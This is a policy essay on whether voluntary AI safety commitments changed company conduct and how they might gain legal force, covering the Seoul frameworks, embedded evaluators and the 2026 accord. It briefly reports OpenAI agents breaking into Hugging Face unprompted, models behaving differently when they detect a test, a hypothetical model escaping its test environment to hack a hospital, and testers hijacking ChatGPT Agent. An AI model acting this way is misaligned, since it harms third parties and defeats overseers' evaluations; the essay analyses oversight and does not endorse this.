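The promise to publish a framework was the best test of whether companies kept their word because it specified a document and a date. People who disagreed about AI policy could still agree on whether Samsung had published one. A company could pass with a poor document, but the Seoul text also listed what the signatories had promised to include, so METR could look for thresholds and conditions for halting development.

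The companies could easily have made some of their promises more precise. The White House promise on watermarks did best partly because many of the companies followed the same technical standard, which gave them and the researchers a clear basis for comparison. The New Delhi promise on testing in more languages set no common method.

The researchers who scored the White House promises recommended that companies publish regular reports, in a standard form, on what they had done about each commitment. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and its actions on each, but did not treat it as proof. The G7 has run a similar scheme since February 2025, a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers, and has published the answers in full. Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that are based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had completed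 the questionnaire by June 2026, and Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

Companies can't show that their model weights are protected by publishing full details of their security, because those details would help a thief. The Seoul text offers a better approach, which companies could apply more widely. They agreed to share details they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their own governments. An official could inspect a company's security in private and announce only whether it had passed. The researchers who gave 11 companies zero for protecting their weights would then have had evidence to score.

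## Whether the promises changed what companies did

An inspector with full access to a company could confirm that it had kept its promise, but the company might have done the same thing without promising anything. Additionality is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the promise, and it can be tiny even when almost every company complies. Suppose ten companies sign a pledge to publish their test results, and a year later nine of them are publishing, so compliance is 90 per cent. If eight of the nine were publishing before they signed, the pledge led at most one company to start, and that company may have been planning to do so anyway.

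That limit applies only to companies that began to publish. A pledge might also keep the other eight from stopping once their results became embarrassing. A before-and-after count would miss this because their behavior would not change. Showing the effect would require similar companies that never signed and did stop. For AI, the signs are not encouraging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed the Seoul promises, and all four later weakened their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

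### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework suits this kind of count because the documents have dates. According to METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, eight months before the summit.

| Company | Signed the Seoul promises | Framework before the summit of 21 May 2024 | Framework afterwards |
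|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 | Revised several times |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 | Revised |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 17 May 2024 | Revised |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere | Yes | None | February 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | None | Draft in February 2025, then a fuller version |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | None | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | None | None on METR's list of December 2025 |

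Ten of the original signatories had published something by the deadline, 10 February 2025. Three of them had done so before the summit, so the promise can account for at most seven. It probably accounts for most of those, because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published in the first ten days of February, and six companies from three countries are very unlikely to have chosen the same ten days by chance. The promise evidently determined when they published, and it may be the reason the smaller ones published at all.

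Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It published its framework four days before the summit, so the simple count includes it among the things companies were doing anyway. But the company must have known the summit was coming and may have hurried to publish in time, in which case the count understates the effect by one.

The frameworks' contents make the promise look less impressive. Six frameworks have thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development. Three of these belong to companies that already had frameworks, so the Seoul promise can account for at most the other three, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework, which the deadline probably produced, has none of these three elements. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company that wrote its first framework in February 2025 then tested its models any differently.

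METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The state enacted it in September 2025, too late to explain the rush that February, but a large developer that still has a framework on its website may now be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise.

Every company on METR's December 2025 list had signed the Seoul promises. This is weaker evidence that signing mattered than it first appears, because nearly all the leading Western developers signed, and the companies left for comparison are mostly Chinese. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that one of them, DeepSeek, released its v3.2 model in December 2025 with documentation that mentioned no safety testing before release, though it allowed that the company might have run tests without saying so. The three Chinese companies that did sign had not published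 frameworks either. Signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers, and a company's home country seems to predict its behaviour better than whether it signed.

### Who signs first

The same problem affects the scores for the 2023 White House promises. Companies that signed in July scored higher than those that signed in September, and members of the industry's own Frontier Model Forum scored higher than non-members. Signing early or joining the Forum may have made companies more careful, or the companies that were already more careful, which also had the most staff to do the work, may have signed first.

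*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the scores, found that the Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. All six had also signed in July, along with only one other company, Inflection AI. The seven July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the six Forum members 74, which implies that Inflection scored about 39, below the September signatories' average of 45. Inflection is only one company, and an unusual case because Microsoft hired away most of its staff in 2024, but its score suggests that signing early did not explain the July group's high average.

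The Forum probably came out of the same discussions as the companies' promise to set up or join a body of that kind. Four of the companies announced it five days after signing, and they can hardly have thought of it in that time. The promises may still be part of the reason it exists.

The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it has scores for only one date. The Forum's members scored 33 percentage points higher than the others, but if they were already that far ahead at the start of 2023, both groups improved equally and membership added nothing. Ruling this out would require knowing how much each group changed. The study also can't measure the effect of signing, because all 16 companies had signed.

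The researchers also did not try to exclude conduct that came before the promises. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, so it was already doing part of what it promised that July. Counting earlier conduct is fair in a study of whether companies act as they said they would, but it does not show whether the promises changed what they did. Wang and colleagues recognized this limitation and wanted the reports they recommended to show what companies had changed because of each promise.

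The promises also did not cover existing products, so a company could sign without changing anything it was selling. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. For the September signatories, officials changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. By the time a company had a model that qualified, it would have had plenty of other reasons to test it.

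Government testing provides better evidence that companies changed their conduct. In July 2025, experts at CAISI, the American testing centre, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI credits this work with making its products more secure.

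This account comes from OpenAI, and the company might have found the flaws later or paid someone else to look for them. But officials working under a voluntary agreement found what its staff had missed, although they did so after the product's release, despite having been given early access.

### Chemical companies and their pledges

Economists have studied voluntary promises for much longer in the chemical industry, where they also had data on companies that did not sign. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on issues such as pollution and plant safety, but the association set no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

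In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox's study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other companies in the industry, using the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government. It found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully say that it had joined and that its pollution had gone down. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

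The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set more precise targets in its 33/50 programme. In 1991 it began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by 50 per cent by the end of 1995. The cuts passed the 50 per cent target a year early. But the EPA measured them from 1988, so the total included reductions that companies had made before the programme began.

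Researchers have disagreed about how much of the rest to credit to the programme:

- In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon compared chemical companies that joined with others that did not, and allowed for the fact that some kinds of company were likelier to join. They found that the programme did reduce releases.
- In 2006 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was already phasing out. Joining then made no difference to emissions in several major industries.
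- In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded that participants were largely continuing a decline that had started before the programme.

The 33/50 programme set numerical targets with dates, a government agency ran it, and the public could look up the emissions of any large plant, whether or not its owner had signed. Responsible Care had codes of practice and a trade association. These differences may explain why at least one careful study found an effect for 33/50, though later studies make that effect uncertain. Most of the AI promises look more like Responsible Care. The Seoul framework is closer to 33/50 in having a deadline, but companies chose their own thresholds and no agency collected the results.

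I would not apply the chemical findings directly to AI. Hundreds of companies took part in the chemical programmes, enough for statistical comparison. In AI, only about a dozen developers matter most, and hardly any of the Western ones refused to sign. AI also has no compulsory register like the one for toxic emissions, so researchers depend on what companies choose to disclose.

Companies that join a voluntary programme may also differ from those that don't. Big polluters were especially likely to join 33/50, presumably because they were under the most pressure, so simply comparing members with non-members could make such a programme look less effective than it was. In AI, the developers already doing the most safety work tended to sign first, which makes the promises look more effective.

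Competition also affects the two industries differently. A chemical company that cuts its waste often saves money, and its rivals gain little from its caution. An AI company that holds back a model may lose customers and staff to a rival within weeks, so a promise that slows a developer down should be harder to keep than a promise to emit less solvent.

But competition can also spread good practice without any promise to a government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few did so, those companies became much more interested in that practice. He has an interest in believing this because it justifies his company's existence. If he is right, some of the improvement among signatories comes from companies copying one another and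 would have happened without the meetings.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The White House accord of September 2026 included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Two signatories soon afterwards let evaluators work inside their companies, but both had already said before the accord that they would.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to May 2026 | METR reviews several of its risk reports | |
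| August 2026 | | METR publishes an investigation of a July incident, after six days on site |
| 12 September | Promises evaluators "employee-like access" | Promises the same |
| 18 September | Announces the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator | |
| 29 September | Signs the accord | Signs the accord |
| 15 October | Announces that six METR staff have begun | |
| 16 November | | Announces pilots with four organisations |

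Anthropic and OpenAI both made the promise 17 days before the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that announced Anthropic's plan, Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing to this step now". He considered it urgent because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Altman replied the same day, calling the evaluators a great idea and writing "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026).

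Anthropic started even earlier and had been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, for which the company had supplied nonpublic material. Eleven days before the accord, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also paying Accenture, though the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

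Nobody outside the White House and the companies can rule out that the accord was already under discussion on 12 September, but other pressures are easier to see. Three days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

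It seems more likely that the accord took the idea from the companies. Similarly, in Seoul, governments asked 16 companies for a kind of document that three of them already had.

OpenAI did link its pilots to the accord, but wrote only that they "also support our commitments" under it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but a company would also say this about something it had already planned. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentioned the accord too, after the company's own earlier commitment.

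The accord may have had a different effect, which was to give OpenAI an easier promise to keep. The two companies' arrangements differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who and how long | Six people, as a continuing arrangement | Separate pilots, including six people from Apollo Research for four months and a six-week visit by Transluce |
| What they can see | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data or some details of model design | Material agreed for each project |
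| Whom they can talk to | Employees, who may speak to METR much as they would to a colleague | For Apollo, mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| What they can publish | Their own findings, with narrow redactions that METR may criticise in public | Their own reports, which OpenAI can redact, with limits on using what employees tell them |

Altman had promised assessors employee-like access, but they have much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

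In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought the pilots plausibly met the accord but not Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning the pledge, and read this as a retreat. I think that is reasonable, although OpenAI might have narrowed its plans even without the accord. If the accord did make the narrower version easier to defend, it led OpenAI to do less than it otherwise would have.

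In September Amodei had promised that Anthropic's evaluators would publish without editorial control. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and by 8 October its position appeared to have softened. By 15 October METR had the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, still needed the company's permission, Infobae reported.

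Access like METR's could eventually make it easier to measure whether summit promises changed what companies did. An evaluator who can read a company's internal plans and question the people who wrote them could find out whether a test was already scheduled before an executive promised it at a summit. OpenAI's four pilots are unlikely to show this at OpenAI because, according to thezvi, none of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

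The better test of the accord is what its other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, do next. Musk had responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Neither promised to let evaluators in. If one of these four now does so on terms like METR's, it will be much more plausible to credit the accord than it is at Anthropic or OpenAI.

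## Whether voluntary promises can be enforced or become law

The White House accord is voluntary, so no court will order Meta or Nvidia to bring in an outside evaluator. People disagree about what such promises lead to. Some see them as a first step towards binding rules, because companies find out what is practical, legislators see that it works, and a law then covers the companies that never signed. Others think promises replace rules, because a president with a signed agreement has less need of a bill, and companies can tell Congress that they are already dealing with the problem.

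Governments have presented voluntary promises both as a step toward law and as an alternative to it. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which accompanied the first White House promises in July 2023, announced that officials were preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Trump signed the 2026 accord while opposing legislation.

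### What the six companies signed

The accord is one page long, and its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Most of the text appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

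| Layer | What the company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats | How dangerous a model may become before the company must act |
| Internal checks | To give a team the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How independent this team must be of the people who build the models |
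| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they may see and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | How soon, and what happens if it does not |

Banks and listed companies have worked in roughly this way for decades. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reasonably argues that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which could be obsolete within a year or two. But the companies accepted no such duty. The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it.

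All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, Nvidia a few months after the others. According to the text in AGORA, those commitments already included setting up internal governance and assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to it, so the second layer mostly repeats an old promise. The outside auditor and the board committee are more specific than anything in the Seoul text. But the four layers leave out the most demanding parts of the Seoul commitments, which were thresholds of intolerable risk and a promise to hold back a model that exceeds them.

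In one clause, which responds to the events of 2026, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nobody can enforce this promise, and federal law may not require the same thing. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that week that the main American law against hacking covers a person who accesses a computer intentionally, which is an awkward fit for a program acting by itself.

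### "Morally binding"

When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they may not find out about them, because the accord does not require anyone to publish an audit. It also gives the signatories no power over a company that ignores it. They agreed only to meet regularly and update their standards. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not specify how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

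Common Dreams (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, who had criticised the first Senate forum three years earlier, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat in the House, complained of "another closed-door meeting" and of promises that companies make and break in secret. The text of this promise was public from the first day, but Clarke's complaint applies to the audits, which may well stay secret.

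Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, objected that about a decade ago social media companies also suggested that existing laws did not fit their technology and offered to police themselves, and that great harm followed. ABC News reported her argument in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Duball reported that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

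The libertarian Cato Institute supported the framework, with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato generally prefers private standards to regulators, so it would not be disappointed if the framework never became law.

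### How a promise could gain legal force

A promise like this could come to have consequences in several ways without Congress passing a law, and in one more way if a legislature acts.

| Route | Who could act | What they would have to prove | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The FTC | The company misled reasonable consumers on something that mattered to them | Inquiry open, no known case |
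| State consumer law | State attorneys general | Broadly the same, under each state's law | Eight suits against OpenAI, none about the accord |
| Directors' duties | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors knowingly ignored a serious fault | No known suit over the accord |
| Contract | Customers, including government agencies | The company broke a term of their own contract | No known contract that includes the accord's terms |
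| Securities law | Investors and the financial regulator | The company told investors something false and important | No known suit over the accord |
| A new law | Whoever the law names | A breach of the law | In force in the EU and California for other promises |

### Deceptive statements

The FTC can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point, meaning one that could affect the consumer's actions. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* traces this test to a 1983 policy statement. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

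In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of telling users that they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order required it to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor check the programme every two years. The FTC did not fine Facebook for breaking its original promises, because the agency can usually get little more than an order for a first offence of this kind. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order.

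The outside assessor did not prevent the violations. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook already knew during the period assessed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. Facebook chose and paid PwC, and the signatories of the accord can likewise choose and pay their auditors.

A case about the accord would be harder than the one about Facebook's privacy settings. A court would want to know whether the promise affected what consumers did, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committee. Claims that use words such as "robust" are also difficult to prove false. Still, the companies wrote that the four layers would give their customers and the public confidence, so they could not easily claim that they had promised consumers nothing. A more precise statement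 would be easier to test. If a company later announced that an independent auditor had found its controls effective, and the auditor had found the opposite, the FTC would have a strong case.

The agency's recent arguments would help it. In July 2026 it proposed treating an AI system's implied promise of accuracy as a statement to consumers, so that secretly altering the system's answers could count as deception. By that reasoning, a signed promise of outside audits can presumably mislead consumers too.

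It is less clear whether the FTC would want to bring such a case. The law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach" under Trump, in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. In 2025 Andrew Ferguson, its chair, cancelled an earlier order against the maker of an AI writing tool because he thought the order burdened innovation. By September 2026 he was insisting that existing law applied to AI agents and that Congress should wait to see whether it was enough before passing new laws. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the agency can enforce the accord's promises and says "the FTC will be watching" if the signatories break them.

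The day after the White House lunch, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that now works inside Anthropic. In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had already run for months when the companies signed the accord, so a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it. The documents may show whether the companies' earlier safety claims were true.

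Khan advised taking the inquiry with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that Trump decides what the FTC does. Trump's control is especially relevant here because he signed the accord himself and has praised the companies' self-policing. After the lunch, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, but did not mention the FTC.

State attorneys general do not answer to the president. On 14 October, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026: *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They accuse it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. One allegation is that OpenAI misled users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*).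 OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

These suits are the closest anyone has come to enforcing what an AI company says about its safety work. The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices, and Arkansas also wants limits on OpenAI's testing of advanced AI and on self-improving models until the company adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. If a court granted Arkansas's request, it would require more of OpenAI than the company agreed to in the accord. But the suits are based on how OpenAI advertised a product, so the states could have brought them without a White House meeting.

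### What directors must do after a bad audit

Scott Kupor, a member of Trump's AI task force, argues that company law can provide the enforcement the accord lacks, because directors have a legal duty to deal with a fault once an outside auditor has reported it to the board.

This duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. They can be personally liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* stresses that liability is hard to prove, since the courts look for "a sustained or systematic failure".

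Kupor is right that an audit changes a director's legal position. Company law punishes directors who ignore a warning far more readily than those who respond to it badly. Suppose an auditor tells the committee that a model can escape its test environment, the committee never discusses the report, and the model later breaks into a hospital's computers. The directors could not plead ignorance, and shareholders would have a serious case. But if the committee had asked the managers for a plan, received a poor one and accepted it in good faith, the directors would probably win.

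Only shareholders, not the hospital, could bring the suit, and any money would go to the company. The shareholders would also have to show that the company itself had suffered a loss, such as a fine or a damages payment, which is much more likely when it has broken a binding rule. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety, which was already subject to law. Delaware judges have been much more reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk, and without a statute on frontier models, they might treat a dangerous model as that kind of risk. Kupor's route would therefore work best if Congress had already passed a law on frontier models, which the accord is supposed to make unnecessary.

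The duty also depends on what directors are supposed to pursue. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary company must focus solely on shareholders' wealth (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, but Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are not. Even at Anthropic, the people the company is meant to benefit cannot sue the directors for striking the balance badly, because Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders with a large enough stake.

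The accord's text gives Kupor some support. The board committee's task is to receive the auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems, which is more than listening. But the text sets no deadline and leaves open what the committee must do if a problem is serious and expensive to fix.

His argument also depends on the auditor finding the fault and reporting it. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or limit the audit to the parts that worked. Desai's firm sells audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these questions open. Kupor's theory may even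 make the problem worse, because if a critical report exposes directors to lawsuits and a mild one does not, directors have a reason to prefer a mild auditor.

Shareholders may never learn of a critical report anyway. Gadinis lists corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew of the trouble long before outsiders did. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose ask for some board records, but they first need a reason to suspect a problem.

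### Contracts and prospectuses

The accord is probably not a contract, because nobody promised the companies anything in return. A customer could still write the accord's terms into its own contract with a company. Gadinis notes that Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which are used to checking their suppliers. A bank could refuse to buy a model without seeing the auditor's report, and could sue or leave if the report turned out to be false.

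The federal government could do the same on a larger scale. If an agency required suppliers to certify that they had carried out all four layers, a false certificate could expose a company to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also lets employees sue on the government's behalf. Trump could order this requirement without Congress. So far his administration has used its buying power in the opposite direction, clashing with Anthropic over the company's self-imposed safety rule against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

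Promises to investors have more legal force than promises to a president. If a company sells shares with a prospectus that contains an important false statement, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, filed on 26 October, opens with a letter from its founders saying they held back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards. If that were untrue, investors would have a much stronger claim than anyone could base on the accord. But the prospectus also warns that Anthropic does not monitor all uses of its models, and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test. Disclosing these weaknesses makes the company harder to sue over them, although it does inform investors and the public.

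### Promises that became law

Some promises have already become binding rules, or at least resembled rules that came later. The order of events helps show who deserves credit for those rules.

| Date | Companies and meetings | Lawmakers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | The European Parliament votes for duties on developers of large general models |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make promises to the White House | |
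| September to December 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks; the Bletchley summit | Biden's executive order; EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | | Scott Wiener introduces a safety bill in California |
| May 2024 | 16 companies make promises in Seoul | EU governments give the AI Act final approval |
| September 2024 | | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the California bill |
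| January and February 2025 | The Seoul deadline passes | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| July to September 2025 | | The EU publishes its code of practice; California enacts Senate Bill 53 |

The White House promises of 2023 became binding fastest. Three months after the first seven companies promised to test their models and protect the weights, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful new models to report to the government on both. The administration that held the meetings also had the legal power to act, so it did not need to persuade a legislature. The order is good evidence that promises are a first step toward binding rules, but executive orders are easy to reverse, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office.

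The EU's AI Act did not turn the Seoul commitments into law, although its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, closely resembles them. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code must write a safety framework, set the levels of risk they will accept and stop if a model exceeds them. But the Act's duties to assess and reduce the risks of such models were settled before companies made the Seoul commitments. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

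Seoul probably influenced the form of the code instead. The Act required officials to take international approaches into account when organising the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned after Bletchley, chaired one of the four drafting groups. By then a dozen companies had published frameworks that the drafters could build on. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act applies to Meta regardless. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

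California's law grew more clearly out of the companies' own promises. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to have safety frameworks, exactly a year before the White House accord. Legislators noted in the bill's findings that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This is almost exactly the argument supporters make for voluntary promises as a first step toward law. Anthropic, which had published the first framework, endorsed the bill.

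The summits played a smaller part. Wiener's first bill, which would also have required written safety protocols, was already in the legislature three months before the Seoul summit. The summit spread the practice of writing such protocols from three companies to about ten by the time Wiener tried again, which made it harder for developers to argue that the requirement was impractical. But companies could still have dropped their frameworks whenever they liked if legislators had not negotiated a milder bill after the first was vetoed.

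The law deals with several weaknesses of voluntary promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which the Seoul text asked for and some companies neglected. The state attorney general can also seek a penalty for a materially false statement about how a developer is following its framework, without showing that the statement influenced anyone's choice of chatbot. Attorney General Rob Bonta told TheWrap in September 2026 that his staff were looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety.

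The penalties are small, however. California can seek at most $1 million per violation, and the law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For these companies, the fine for a single violation is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, while EU fines can reach 3 per cent or more.

A law that enforces companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a promise to pause in certain conditions, but not for deciding against a pause it promised only to consider. Anthropic replaced its firm commitment to pause with a weaker one in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The timing proves little about the law's influence, because Anthropic's worry about competitors is enough to explain the change, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the same incentive.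 The EU avoids some of this problem because its AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks, whatever they write in their frameworks.

A private lawsuit also cites Senate Bill 53. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the hack of Hugging Face. They accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and cite Senate Bill 53 to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence, Duball reported. If a court agrees, a law that grew out of company promises will have helped outsiders sue over something that none of those promises mentioned.

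### A law modelled on the accord

The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law, and National Law Review suggests the document may matter more as a model for legislation than for its current effects. Congress could require the four layers, and a regulator could set minimum standards for auditors' independence, methods and reporting, while leaving most technical details to the companies and evaluators. The signatories would find it awkward to oppose such a bill after writing that the controls were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

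The phrase "may make sense" does not commit them to anything, though, and the president who signed beside them does not want a law. The legislators behind the federal bills now before Congress were working on them before the lunch, and the bills go well beyond the accord by giving the government power to block dangerous models. So far the accord has been most useful politically to Johnson, who presented its voluntary standards as a way to provide oversight. In its first two months, it has worked more as a replacement for federal rules than as a step towards them.

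A federal law that copied the accord could leave the public with less protection in some respects. California requires developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, and the accord requires neither. The accord does call for an independent audit, a requirement California dropped from Senate Bill 53 before passing it. If Congress enacted the four layers and overrode state law, as many Republicans would like, developers would have to hire an auditor but could stop telling the public what they had promised to do.
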